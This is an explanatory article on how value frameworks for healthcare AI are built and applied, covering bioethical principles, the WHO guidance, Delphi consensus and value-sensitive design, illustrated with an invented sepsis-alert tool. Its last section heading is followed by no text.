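# Value frameworks for healthcare AI: how lists of goods such as consent, supervision, monitoring and redress are built and put into practice

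## What a value framework for healthcare AI is

A value framework for healthcare AI is a structured list of values and what each one requires of the people who build, buy and use AI in medicine. It usually moves from broad moral standards, such as respect for a patient's choices, to concrete arrangements, such as a consent procedure, a test on local patients or a way to complain. Governments, health services and international agencies have written such lists.

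A developer, the organisation that makes an AI system, can use a value framework when choosing data and deciding what to test. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or insurer that uses the system, and it needs the framework when deciding whether to buy, who will monitor the results and when to switch the system off. Regulators consult such frameworks when they write rules for what may reach the market, and research ethics committees consult them when they review a study before it begins. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, wrote its 2021 guidance mainly for health ministries, with separate advice for developers and for hospitals. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reissued the full text in 2022 as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*.

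Nearly two-thirds of the countries in WHO's European Region already use AI in diagnostics and half have introduced chatbots for patients, but only 8% have an AI strategy specific to health, as Stanciuc reported in *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (2026). A national strategy is not a value framework, and a hospital can have good rules even if its country has no such strategy. Still, many hospitals in the region probably have little guidance from their own governments.

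### The systems concerned, and an invented example

Four kinds of system come up most often. Image readers look for disease in scans, X-rays or photographs of skin. Risk scores use a patient's record to estimate the chance of an event such as a fall or an infection. Language models draft notes, summarise records and answer questions. Other tools help insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment or a longer stay.

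These systems fail in different ways, and some failures are harder to detect than others. A biopsy can show whether an image reader was right about a mole, but no single test shows whether a page of advice was good, and a patient whose insurer refuses payment may never learn that software played a part. The clinician's role also varies. *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice*, an ethical analysis of language models in medicine, assumes that doctors use the model for support and make the decision themselves. That assumption does not hold for a chatbot that patients consult alone, so a framework built on it will not cover that use.

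Take an invented example of a risk score. A hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, and 500 of them have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The hospital installs a tool that reads each patient's record and alerts a nurse when it estimates a high risk. Over a year the results are these:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alert | 400 | 1,900 | 2,300 |
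| Tool stays silent | 100 | 7,600 | 7,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a system correctly flags. Here it is 400 of 500, or 80%, and the tool misses the other 100 patients. The tool also raises 1,900 false alarms, which are alerts for people without the condition. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 400 of 2,300, or 17%. The nurses get about six alerts a day, of which roughly one is real.

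The tool flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis, but only 17% of its alerts are correct. The second figure is much lower because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by nineteen to one. The tool wrongly flags only a fifth of the patients without sepsis, but that is 1,900 of 9,500, compared with 400 correct alerts. If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients had sepsis and the tool made errors at the same rates, it would correctly flag 1,600 and wrongly flag 1,600 of the remaining 8,000, so half of its alerts would be correct. A predictive value measured in one hospital therefore does not apply to another where the condition is rarer or more common.

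Totals can also hide the tool's poor performance for one group of patients. Of the 10,000 admissions, 1,000 are patients in group B, and 50 of them have sepsis. The tool flags 30 of those 50, a sensitivity of 60%. It flags 370 of the 450 other patients with sepsis, or 82%.

Whether this is a good tool depends partly on facts, such as how many cases the nurses caught before they had it and what happens to a patient after a false alarm. It also depends on what the hospital owes its patients.

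### The four principles of biomedical ethics

Writers on healthcare AI commonly approach that second part through four principles from medical ethics. The modern history of these principles begins in 1974, when the US Congress created a national commission on protecting people who take part in research. The commission's Belmont Report set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 1979 the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which covered health care as well as research and listed four.

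Compost Collective's *Health Care Ethics* (2025), a textbook chapter, briefly defines all four. Autonomy means respecting people's choices and giving them the information to choose well. Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means not causing harm. Justice means treating patients fairly. All four apply to the invented sepsis tool. The 400 patients it catches count in its favour under beneficence. The 1,900 false alarms are a concern under non-maleficence, because some will lead to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics. The tool's lower sensitivity for group B is a matter of justice, and whether anyone told the patients about the tool is a matter of autonomy.

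Beauchamp and Childress meant each principle as a *prima facie* duty, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Such a duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand, so the principles alone do not determine what to do when they conflict. Chemotherapy damages the body, and a doctor who treated non-maleficence as absolute could never give it. Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient without consent because saving the patient's life outweighs waiting for an answer. Most people agree about which duty is weightier in these two cases, but they may disagree about the sepsis tool. If the hospital sets it to raise alerts at a lower level of risk, it will catch some of the 100 missed patients but add to the 1,900 false alarms. Neither beneficence nor non-maleficence specifies how many more false alarms are acceptable for each additional patient caught.

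Beauchamp and Childress accept this. In their account, people decide by balancing, which means reasoning about which norm should prevail when two conflict. *Compassionate Principlism* reproduces the example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library and must decide whether to stay late with a patient. She considers how urgent each need is and whether a colleague could step in. The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert thought this conceded too much. They called the principles "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters", with no underlying theory of how one bears on another, a criticism that *AI Ethics beyond Principles* applies to the AI debate. Beauchamp and Childress reply that the principles' lack of content lets people fit them to a particular situation.

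Both sides seem to have a point. The four principles are too general to determine where a hospital should set an alert threshold, and turning a principle into a duty that someone can check is separate work. But a list of things to consider is still useful, because a committee that goes through all four principles is less likely to approve the sepsis tool on its overall sensitivity without looking at group B. The scoping review *Ethics of AI in healthcare* similarly describes the principles as a starting point for ethical practice that was not designed to be a complete moral theory.

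People can also use the same word for different things, so users of a framework that lists "justice" without defining it have to guess what it means. The Compost Collective chapter illustrates justice with a doctor who must not discriminate by gender or race. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, a study of systems that read medical images, treats justice as the fair distribution of resources. The problem with the sepsis tool is the 20 patients it missed in group B if justice means not discriminating, but it might equally be the nursing hours that false alarms take from other patients if justice means distributing resources fairly.

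Some critics object to the list itself. Compost Collective report that postcolonial and feminist writers regard the emphasis on individual autonomy as a Western view that its defenders present as universal. In some communities, families decide together or leave the decision to an elder, and individual consent forms are foreign to them. Amohia Boulton has described a Māori-owned health research centre in New Zealand whose staff work instead from Māori principles such as *whanaungatanga* (kinship). A consent rule that assumes each patient decides alone may therefore not suit everyone a hospital treats.

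### Ends and instrumental goods

A framework's list includes both ends and instrumental goods. An end is something that people value for its own sake, such as a patient's well-being. An instrumental good is something that they value because it serves an end. Monitoring is an instrumental good because hospitals track an AI system's performance to catch faults that could hurt someone. If they could know that a system would never fail, they would have no reason to keep tracking it.

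That suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether anything would still be missing if some other means had fully secured the end. For monitoring the answer is no, but for consent it is less clear. Asking patients' permission protects them from harm, because a patient may know of an allergy or a fear that the record omits. But if a doctor gave a perfectly safe treatment without asking, many people would say that the doctor had still wronged the patient. On that view, consent is part of respecting a person as well as a protection, so it is both an end and an instrumental good. Privacy is similar. WHO's experts, in the ITU edition, derive it both from respect for autonomy, since it lets people control sensitive information about themselves, and from the duty to avoid harm.

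The distinction between instrumental goods and ends changes what counts as success. An instrumental good succeeds only if it has the intended effect. A monitoring committee that meets every month but never notices a fall in sensitivity has achieved nothing, however complete its minutes. When a good is also an end, leaving it out is a failure even if patients were no worse off. A procedure can also have the right name and serve neither purpose. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that truly autonomous consent needs meaningful alternatives, which patients often lack, and Compost Collective raise the worry that consent then works mainly as a legal device for shifting responsibility from clinicians to patients. Philosophers dispute which values are ends, and anyone writing a framework has to take some position on this.

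### The WHO principles

By 2021 governments, companies and others had published something like 100 sets of principles for AI in general, but none specific to health had been put forward for adoption worldwide. WHO's expert group of 20 people set out to fill that gap. They began from four basic requirements that match Beauchamp and Childress's principles, and arrived at six principles for AI, which the ITU edition explains at length:

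- Protect human autonomy. People stay in control of medical decisions, patients understand the part that AI plays in their care, and the law protects privacy and valid consent.
- Promote human well-being, safety and the public interest. Systems meet standards of safety, accuracy and efficacy before use, and someone measures their performance afterwards.
- Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility. Developers and institutions publish enough, early enough, for the public to debate a system's design and use, and they explain it in terms that the audience can follow.
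- Foster responsibility and accountability. People answer for using a system under the right conditions, and anyone whom it harms can question the decision and obtain redress.
- Ensure inclusiveness and equity. Systems serve people whatever their age, sex, income or ethnicity, and do not build in bias against particular groups.
- Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. Institutions keep assessing a system in real use, withdraw it if necessary, and plan for its energy use and its effects on jobs.

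The list mixes ends and means. Anyone would count well-being as an end, but the experts defend transparency largely because it improves the quality of systems and lets evaluators find errors. Monitoring appears under safety, equity and responsiveness. A hospital that assigned each principle to a different department could end up with three teams monitoring the same tool, or with none because each assumed another was doing it.

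The principles are detailed enough to use in assessing a plan. In *The ethics of advancing artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Katirai (2023) divided them into 30 items and found 101 sentences in a Japanese government research plan for "AI hospitals" that touched on at least one. Of these, 44 concerned well-being and safety, and 43 of those were general statements of expected benefits, such as a lighter workload for staff. All 14 references to autonomy concerned privacy. She found no references to patients' consent to the use of their data, to redress or to the sixth principle. The plan's wording is weak evidence of what hospitals later did, and the exact counts are somewhat uncertain because Katirai coded the plan alone and had to choose a single item where several overlapped. Still, the coding limits don't easily explain why the planners wrote so much about how AI would help patients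 and almost nothing about what patients could do if it went wrong.

WHO has since added to the 2021 guidance. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large multi-modal models, which include today's chatbots and can take in and produce text, images and other kinds of data. According to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, it contains over 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and healthcare providers. In September 2026 WHO addressed research ethics committees in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). The report was written partly because a commercial product can follow the underlying research in as little as 12 months, and partly because ethics committees do not yet apply WHO's AI principles when they review such research, five years after the principles were published.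 A policy brief of November 2026 covers liability in the European Region. According to its abstract, in Latest Health News' *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), patients may struggle to prove fault when AI has contributed to a clinical decision.

### Six goods and the ends they serve

Six concrete goods recur across these documents. Evaluation before use serves patients' safety by showing whether a system works on people like those it will be used for. Correcting dataset bias, meaning patterns in health data that make a system work less well for some groups, serves fairness. Informed consent serves patients' authority over their own care. Human supervision, in which a person checks the system's outputs and can reject them, serves patients' well-being by stopping some errors before they reach patients. Monitoring serves safety over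 time, since patients, practice and data change after a system goes into use. Redress, which may be an explanation, a corrected decision, compensation or a change that prevents a repetition, serves justice for people whom the other five goods did not protect.

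## Choosing the values and sorting ends from means

The six goods are a small selection from a very long list of candidates. Compilers find candidates by reading published work, deriving them from general principles, polling experts or asking patients, and many combine these methods. Each method misses some candidates, and none automatically separates ends from means, so compilers have to do that themselves.

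### Values in the published literature

A scoping review of 115 articles on AI in health found 100 different values in them. Trust was the most discussed, with 52 articles making a notable claim about it. Privacy came next, and the rest of the top ten were transparency, autonomy, freedom from bias, justice, safety, explainability, accountability and accuracy. The reviewers did not count passing mentions, because the many papers that only named a value would have obscured the few that had something to say about it.

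Other reviewers have counted very different numbers of principles. *Artificial intelligence in hospitals* lists 18, drawn from 15 papers. Palmer-Coll, Brokke and Calvo (2026), in *A Qualitative Evidence Synthesis on the Bioethical Issues of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found 73 proposed principles in 180 studies. The most common were transparency (35 studies), explicability and justice (34 each) and privacy (29). They define explicability as people being able to understand how a system reached its output and establish who is responsible for the consequences.

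The totals depend heavily on how finely a reviewer separates words with similar meanings. Palmer-Coll and colleagues say that many of their 73 principles were synonyms or overlapped. The review of 115 articles lists transparency and explainability separately, although authors often use "transparency" as an umbrella term that includes explainability. Merging the two could change the ranking. A list of 100 values therefore does not necessarily mean that a hospital has 100 separate things to look after.

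Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Patients' well-being is discussed less than accuracy and is not among the ten most discussed values, probably because ethicists take it for granted and write about what is new or disputed. A count like this therefore mostly measures what authors argue about. The reviewers seem to have known this, since they separated out a group of rarely discussed values that might point to neglected issues.

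Reading what the articles say about each value is more useful for sorting ends from means than counting how often they mention it. Most authors treat transparency as a means of finding errors and bias, informing patients' consent, and holding someone accountable. Trust is usually the end that other values serve, but it can also be a means, as when patients agree to share their data only because they trust the people asking. It is doubtful that trust belongs among the ends, for reasons given below.

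### Values derived from principles

Someone compiling a list of values can instead start from the four principles of biomedical ethics and ask what each requires of AI. The main evidence that this would cover everything comes from *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, in which Gorelik and colleagues sorted the patient-related issues in 227 papers under the four principles and found that every issue fitted at least one. But they call the principles a foundation for other frameworks and do not claim that these are sufficient.

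The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gorelik and colleagues set out to categorise the issues under these four headings, and the headings are very broad. Almost any complaint about a medical AI system could count as a harm, a missed benefit, an unfairness or a failure to respect someone's choices. Their comparison with the general principles of "responsible AI", which are not specific to medicine, is more informative. They found two themes under beneficence with no counterpart in the general principles: patients' experience and their relationship with clinicians, and the social and human side of health services. A hospital that borrowed a general-purpose list from a technology company could easily miss both.

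Different starting principles also lead to different lists. Palmer-Coll and colleagues sorted their 73 proposals a second time, under the personalist ethics of Elio Sgreccia, a Catholic bioethicist. His four principles are the defence of physical life; freedom and responsibility; totality (the good of the whole person); and sociability and subsidiarity. Unlike Beauchamp and Childress, he ranks his principles, with physical life as the most basic. The same proposals fit both schemes, but Sgreccia's ranking would resolve some conflicts that Beauchamp and Childress leave to judgement.

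No one can derive the concrete goods from principles alone. Beneficence alone does not imply that a hospital should monitor its sepsis tool. The hospital also has to know that the tool's performance can change after installation, which is a fact about software and patients. Compilers who know a lot about ethics but little about how these systems fail may produce a morally sound list that omits something important.

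### What agreement among experts shows

Many compilers of value lists consult a panel of experts, usually through a Delphi survey. Panel members rate a set of statements separately, usually without knowing how each of the others responded. The organisers revise the statements in light of the comments and repeat the survey, for two or more rounds in all. They keep the statements that reach a set level of agreement.

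Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026) used this method to reach agreement on the 55 recommendations in *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*. The recommendations cover AI models that use patients' reports about their own health, usually from questionnaires, and data about them from phones and wearable devices. The researchers reviewed the literature, arranged what they found under the four principles plus a fifth heading for transparency and accountability, and turned it into statements. They invited 35 experts in fields such as AI, bioethics, clinical research and data protection. Of these, 23 completed the first round, and the researchers recruited four more for the second. The panel came mainly from Southern Europe.

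A recommendation passed if at least 80% of participants agreed or strongly agreed, which would be 22 people if all 27 answered. Those that passed included consent that patients can revise over time, continuous validation of models, regular impact assessments and human oversight. Most of these are instrumental goods, but the researchers grouped them under principles, so a reader can at least see what each is supposed to serve.

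The result shows that most of a small, informed group found the 55 statements acceptable. How strongly their agreement supports a statement depends on what it is about. People who build and test models probably know whether a model needs revalidation as it learns from new data, so their agreement on that is decent evidence. Their expertise counts for less on a moral question. For example, a specialist in data protection has no special insight into how many false alarms a ward should tolerate to catch one more case of sepsis.

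The method also tends to confirm what the organisers already think. The statements came from the researchers' own review, so anything the review missed could also be missing from the consensus. Seringa and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking open questions in the first round and putting the new suggestions to the panel in the second. General wording also makes agreement easier. Few experts would vote against regular impact assessments, but more might object if the statement specified who pays for one and what finding should stop a purchase. Agreement also does not always mean that people think a list is right. In 2026, 72 of 75 people who assessed a set of ten principles for health professionals agreed that it clearly defined what professionalism with AI requires, which is mainly a judgement about clarity.

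Organisers may also publish something different from what their panel agreed to. *Changes Made After the Last Delphi Survey Round* records that the organisers of a Delphi survey on medical AI, run from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, reworded eight statements after the last round. The original version of one stated that healthcare workers must always control medical AI and that "autonomous AI must be avoided". The organisers added "whenever possible or unnecessary", on the grounds that some cases might call for autonomous AI. They also added "whenever reasonable" to a statement that patients must always know when AI is used and have a choice about it. The new versions may well be more realistic, but they are weaker, and the experts did not vote on them.

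There is also a practical case for seeking agreement. Bioethics Today's *Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare* describes the working groups of CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, which brought together technology firms, clinicians, government agencies, patient advocates and academics. The article argues that people are more likely to adopt guidelines in which they recognise their own concerns. That seems right, and even a good list has to be adopted to protect anyone. But if firms help write the guidelines that will bind them, the agreement may partly reflect what those firms were willing to accept. Some of the studies Palmer-Coll and colleagues reviewed raise a similar worry, that companies will choose the principles that let them carry on as before.

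### Asking patients

Patients have an obvious claim to a say in choosing the values, since the values are supposed to serve them, but they often take part late or through representatives. Seringa and colleagues invited patient representatives who were active in advocacy organisations or advisory councils. These representatives are usually well informed but may not be typical patients. Palmer-Coll and colleagues drew up an ethics checklist for clinicians and sent it to medical colleges and patient associations for comment, but got no response.

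When patients are left out, someone else may choose the end for them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a review, gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life. Some patients would rather have a shorter time with fewer side effects. A more accurate ranking would not help them, because longer life is not their first priority. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall has proposed designing such systems so that patients' values can alter the ranking. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* suggests that this may not be necessary if doctors know what a system is designed to achieve and talk to patients about what matters to them.

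Patients may also rank values differently from the people who write about those values. Privacy was the second most discussed value in the 115 articles, but one of those articles reports that people with a cancer diagnosis are less inclined to think about privacy. In König and colleagues' studies of two public-sector algorithms, citizens who had to choose between values clearly preferred effectiveness to transparency and to public involvement in the design. Patients may not answer as citizens judging a government's software did, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it gives anyone compiling a list of values some reason to doubt that the ones ethicists discuss most are the ones patients would choose.

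But people's preferences can be unjust. In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues collected more than 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People preferred to save more lives, but they also favored people of high social status over those of low status, and people of healthy weight over those who were overweight. Awad and colleagues recommended only the three strongest preferences as a basis for policy: humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Choosing preferences by their strength is questionable, since a prejudice can be strong and widely shared. Many doctors would also object to favoring the young over the elderly as a general rule for medicine.

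*Ethics of AI in Medicine* therefore warns against blindly following public preferences and recommends a method called collective reflective equilibrium. This involves comparing those preferences with ethical theories and principles, and looking for the position that makes them as coherent as possible. The method seems better than relying on either alone, but it gives whoever runs the process considerable power to decide which preferences count as considered views and which as prejudices.

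Choosing whom to ask is a smaller, practical difficulty. Suppose the hospital in the invented sepsis example surveyed 100 of its 10,000 admissions at random. About ten of the 100 would be from group B, and about five of the 100 would have had sepsis. The tool works worst for group B patients with sepsis, but on average the sample would include fewer than one of them. The hospital would have to seek these patients out, and it could not ask those who had died.

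### The ends behind a list of recommendations

However the list was produced, its compiler then has to work out what each item is for. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* reproduces nine recommendations by Afnan and colleagues on using AI to select embryos for in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Clinics had begun to use AI that assesses embryos from time-lapse video, without any randomised trial comparing its choices with those of human embryologists. The list does not include the ends that the recommendations serve, so the last two columns below are an interpretation.

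| Recommendation | What it makes possible | End |
|---|---|---|
| Replicable, interpretable tools and data | Other people can check the results and find errors | Patients' well-being |
| Well-designed randomised trials | Clinics learn whether the AI improves on embryologists | Patients' well-being |
| Surveillance after introduction | Clinics notice faults that appear later | Patients' well-being |
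| Regulation that requires interpretable AI whenever possible | Developers have a reason to build models that others can check | Patients' well-being |
| Public funding for transparent development, and open code | People without a commercial interest can test the models | Patients' well-being |
| Secure data, with ethical sharing | Patients keep control of sensitive facts, and researchers can improve models | Privacy; well-being of future patients |
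| Fully informed consent to the use of AI | Patients can refuse | Respect for patients' choices |
| Patients' values included in the AI where possible | The AI ranks embryos by what the patients care about | Respect for patients' choices; well-being |
| Training for clinicians | Clinicians use the models properly and explain them | Well-being; respect for patients' choices |

Seven of the nine values are purely instrumental. The other two, informed consent and the inclusion of patients' values, are arguably ends as well. Some of the seven are several steps away from any end. For example, a regulator requires interpretable models so that an embryologist can see why a model prefers one embryo and may notice a mistake before the transfer. This requirement doesn't help the patient if the embryologist never looks at the explanation.

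Writing down the ends also makes gaps in the recommendations easier to see. None of the nine specifies how much better than an embryologist the AI must be, whether it should work equally well for different groups of patients, or what a couple can do if a faulty model led a clinic to discard a good embryo.

Two of the nine recommendations call for interpretable AI, but the text of *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that good evidence for using a system matters most. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked, because it helped patients. On this view, an explanation is useful, particularly for predicting the conditions in which a system will work, but using a system can be justified without one. So it matters whether explainability is an end or a means, and ethicists have debated this at length.

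### Whether explicability is a fifth principle

Some writers want to add explicability to the four principles. If it is a basic principle, the lack of an explanation always counts against a system, even when an explanation would achieve nothing further, although other considerations may outweigh that lack. Treating explicability as a means to other goods makes the lack count only where an explanation would have helped someone.

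The case for adding explicability is mostly practical. *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* recommends the four principles plus explicability as a guide for doctors in intensive care, because it is distinctively hard to understand how an AI system arrived at its recommendation. Doctors already know the four, and the fifth reminds them to ask whether they can explain or override what the system recommends. This is a reasonable argument for putting explicability on a checklist, but a checklist can usefully include means as well as ends, so the argument does not establish that explicability has the same moral standing as the other four.

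Opponents reply that the existing principles already call for explanations where they are needed. A patient choosing between treatments needs to know what the recommendation is based on, and respect for autonomy is a reason to tell them. If no one can tell why a tool performs badly for one group, justice and non-maleficence give the hospital a reason to find out.

Palmer-Coll and colleagues ended up close to this position. In their abstract they refer to the need to include explicability as a fifth principle, but in their discussion they conclude that, for the moment, it is a value and not a principle. They argue that it mostly extends autonomy, since doctors have always had to explain what they do to patients, and that it has no use in the parts of medicine where there is no AI. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if doctors have always owed patients explanations, explicability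 applies well beyond AI. The argument from autonomy is better and does not depend on the other.

The organisers of the Jaume I survey asked experts directly about ends and means. The first questionnaire offered 32 candidates for new principles, from governance to sustainability. In the second round, the organisers moved these to a list of values and asked whether four of them should be independent principles: accountability and responsibility (taken together), explicability, transparency and trustworthiness. They said they wanted to know which had enough intrinsic, as opposed to instrumental, value. All four ended up in the survey's *Table of Excluded Items*.

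Exclusion may mean only that too few experts agreed with a statement. The same table includes both the statement that consent to medical AI should generally be required and its opposite. It gives no vote counts, so any of the four could have missed narrowly or by a lot. None of the four is among the excluded values, though contestability is. The experts therefore seem to have accepted all four as values without agreeing that any was a new principle.

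This matches the conclusion of Palmer-Coll and colleagues, but the two results are not independent. Palmer-Coll and Calvo work at the same university. The survey's organisers also took their categories of ethical issues from a previous review, and these closely match the categories of Palmer-Coll and colleagues, including the unusual label "technological imperialism" for the power of a few AI companies over healthcare. The agreement is still some evidence, because the experts were free to answer differently.

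On balance, explicability looks instrumental in most clinical uses, but that view seems incomplete in at least one kind of case. If an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment on the advice of an AI system and gives no reason, many people would say the insurer has wronged the patient, even if the refusal was correct. Explaining the refusal may be part of treating the patient with respect, as asking for consent is. A compiler could recognise this by requiring reasons for refusals, without making explicability a principle for every use of AI.

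### When people mistake a means for an end

A common argument for sorting ends from means is that confusing them does harm. If a hospital treats a means as an end, the argument goes, it will keep pursuing that means where it no longer serves any purpose, and will give up something valuable to do so.

Whether explainability is an end or a means can affect which tool a hospital should choose. Suppose the hospital in the invented example could replace its sepsis tool with a simpler one that shows the reasons for each alert and raises the same number of false alarms, but catches 375 of the 500 patients with sepsis instead of 400. If explanation is an end, the hospital has some reason to accept 25 more missed cases. If it is a means, the hospital first has to find out what the nurses would do with the reasons. They may examine every flagged patient anyway, and then the replacement is a mistake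 because the reasons don't help. But if the reasons reveal that many alerts rest on an old or mistyped blood result, nurses could dismiss those alerts quickly and spend the time on other patients, which might make the simpler tool the better choice.

So the argument holds in this case, but it does not show that explanations are unnecessary. The conflict between explainability and accuracy is also not inevitable. Many authors assume that explainable systems are less accurate, while others think developers can make a system explainable with little or no loss of accuracy.

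Trust is a clearer example. The literature treats it mainly as an end, and Starke and colleagues (2025) note that experts from different disciplines disagree about what trust in healthcare AI is. A hospital that made trust its goal could successfully campaign to increase nurses' confidence in the sepsis tool and harm patients as a result. The tool gives no alert for 20 of the 50 group B patients who have sepsis, and a nurse who trusted it would be less likely to check on them. People may not need much encouragement to trust AI either, since researchers have observed experts relying hastily on an AI system's judgements even after being told to think critically about each one.

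Trust in a healthcare AI tool is valuable only when the tool deserves it. The philosophers La Rosa and Danks distinguish trust based on a system's reliability from trust based on understanding how it works, and in both cases people can check more than how confident they feel. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that trusting an AI system is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Either way, a framework would do better to list reliability for each group of patients and treat trust as a result of it.

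These arguments are based on cases and do not show how often hospitals make the mistake. The opposite mistake is also possible. A hospital that regards consent purely as a protection against harm may stop asking patients for it once it believes a tool is safe.

A means can also serve more than one end. Suppose a trial convinces the hospital that its sepsis tool works, and the hospital stops recording how the tool reached each result. Safety may suffer little, but if the tool misses a patient and the family asks what happened, nobody will be able to tell them. Before dropping an instrumental good, the hospital would need to check every end the good serves, which is much easier if the framework names those ends next to each item.

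## Turning a value into a requirement that can be checked

A hospital may agree that its sepsis tool should be safe and still have no way to tell whether it is. To find out, it needs a requirement, which is a statement of what must be done, by whom, to what threshold and with what evidence. Bioethicists and engineers have developed separate methods for turning values into requirements, but neither provides a way to choose the number for the threshold.

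### Specification in bioethics

Specification means adding detail to a general norm until it gives guidance in a particular kind of case. The philosopher Henry Richardson introduced the method in 1990, and Beauchamp and Childress took it up in later editions of their book. As Furlan describes it in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), a writer starts from a norm such as "respect autonomy" and adds clauses about who must do what to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. One result is the norm that doctors should respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives (instructions about future treatment) once those patients can no longer decide for themselves.

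Richardson set three conditions for narrowing a norm. Anything that fully satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original. The new clauses must add substance, so simply writing in an exception does not count. They must also be relevant to the original norm, which rules out, for example, a rule to follow advance directives only on weekdays.

Specification can also settle some conflicts. When a patient refuses a treatment that would help, a doctor cannot follow both "respect autonomy" and "do good". A writer can add clauses about whether the patient is competent and how large and certain the benefit is. The two norms may then be compatible, because one covers refusals by competent patients and the other covers patients who cannot decide.

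But whoever writes those clauses has already decided that a competent refusal outweighs a medical benefit. The bioethicist Robert Veatch objected that specification seems to imply a ranking of principles within a limited domain, and the method does not supply the ranking. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) goes further, arguing that specifying a principle always involves a view of what is good and bad for people, and that Beauchamp and Childress have no theory of this. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* instead defends specification, or something very like it, as indispensable to any applied ethics. Both claims could be true, since a hospital cannot act on "do no harm" without filling in the details, and the details will reflect someone's view of which harms matter most.

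### The values hierarchy in design

Engineers face a similar problem, since they cannot build "privacy" into an app without deciding what the app should do. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) describes the values hierarchy, a tool he proposed for this in 2013. The hierarchy has a value at the top, norms below it that state what respecting the value means in a given context, and design requirements at the bottom. A designer moves down the hierarchy by making the value and norms more specific, and moves up by asking what a requirement is for. This question also helps to check an existing list, because a requirement may not be worth meeting if nobody can name the value it serves.

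IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on farming technology, uses autonomy as an example of a value. One norm for autonomy is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and the requirements include always showing users the available options, with the pros and cons of each. Norms do not follow logically from values, nor requirements from norms, so another designer could accept the same value and norm and write different requirements.

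Designers can also disagree about what a value means. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control, the app can collect more but must let users choose who sees what and change their minds. If it means that information goes only where people would find it appropriate, such as to a patient's doctor but not their employer, the designers have to find out beforehand what people expect and build that into the app. Similarly, a hospital that wants its sepsis tool to do no harm has to decide whether an unnecessary blood test is a harm or only an inconvenience.

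The hierarchy is one tool within value-sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed to take account of moral values throughout the design of a technology. The approach combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work identifies the values at stake and possible conflicts between them. Empirical work examines what the people affected need and care about, including those who never use the technology. For the sepsis tool, this includes the patients, since only the nurses see its alerts. Technical work examines how the technology's features support or undermine the values.

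Few published health AI projects seem to go through this whole process. Long, Novak and Walsh (2024), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, found 819 articles from 2022 to January 2024, of which nine were relevant. Six mainly identified values, and only two went as far as prototypes. The reviewers searched a single database, so they may have missed some projects. One of the nine shows a value changing a design. Cagliero and colleagues studied the views of 17 patients, clinicians and designers on a tool that predicts death, intended to help doctors decide when to discuss end-of-life care. Afterwards, one of the team's priorities was to make clear that the prediction was only for identifying patients who needed that discussion.

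### A full chain for the sepsis tool

Suppose the hospital in the invented example starts from non-maleficence. The tool's 1,900 false alarms a year could harm patients in several ways, and the hospital begins with antibiotics, which can cause allergic reactions and other side effects in people who did not need them. A complete chain might look like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Non-maleficence |
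| Norm | The tool's false alarms should not lead doctors to give patients antibiotics that they do not need |
| Question | How many patients without sepsis received antibiotics within six hours of an alert this quarter? |
| Owner | The chief pharmacist, by name |
| Threshold | No more than 50 patients |
| Evidence | The log of alerts, the prescribing records, and a doctor's review of each case to establish whether the patient had sepsis |
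| On failure | The pharmacist tells the medical director within seven days. Within 30 days the director changes how staff respond to alerts, sets the tool to alert only at a higher level of risk, or switches the alerts off |

The figure of 50 does not follow from non-maleficence. The tool raises about 475 false alarms a quarter, so the hospital is accepting unnecessary antibiotics after roughly one in ten of them to get about 100 correct alerts. The requirement also does not meet Richardson's conditions, because a hospital that gave 45 patients a drug they did not need would still satisfy it. The threshold already balances avoiding harm against doing good, much as Veatch's objection would predict.

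The threshold works better as a fixed number of patients than as a percentage of false alarms. If the hospital had allowed antibiotics after 10% of false alarms, an update that doubled the false alarms would also have doubled the number of patients it could treat unnecessarily. The hospital would also need a comparable count from before it installed the tool, to estimate how many of these patients would have received antibiotics anyway.

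Doctors could also easily meet the requirement in a way that defeats its purpose, by withholding antibiotics from every flagged patient until the laboratory results arrived. That could be disastrous for patients who do have sepsis. The hospital therefore needs a companion requirement, derived from beneficence, on how quickly patients with sepsis receive treatment. Switching the alerts off would mean losing correct alerts for about 33 patients a month, which is a reason to give the director several options instead of making a shutdown automatic.

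### How published frameworks do it

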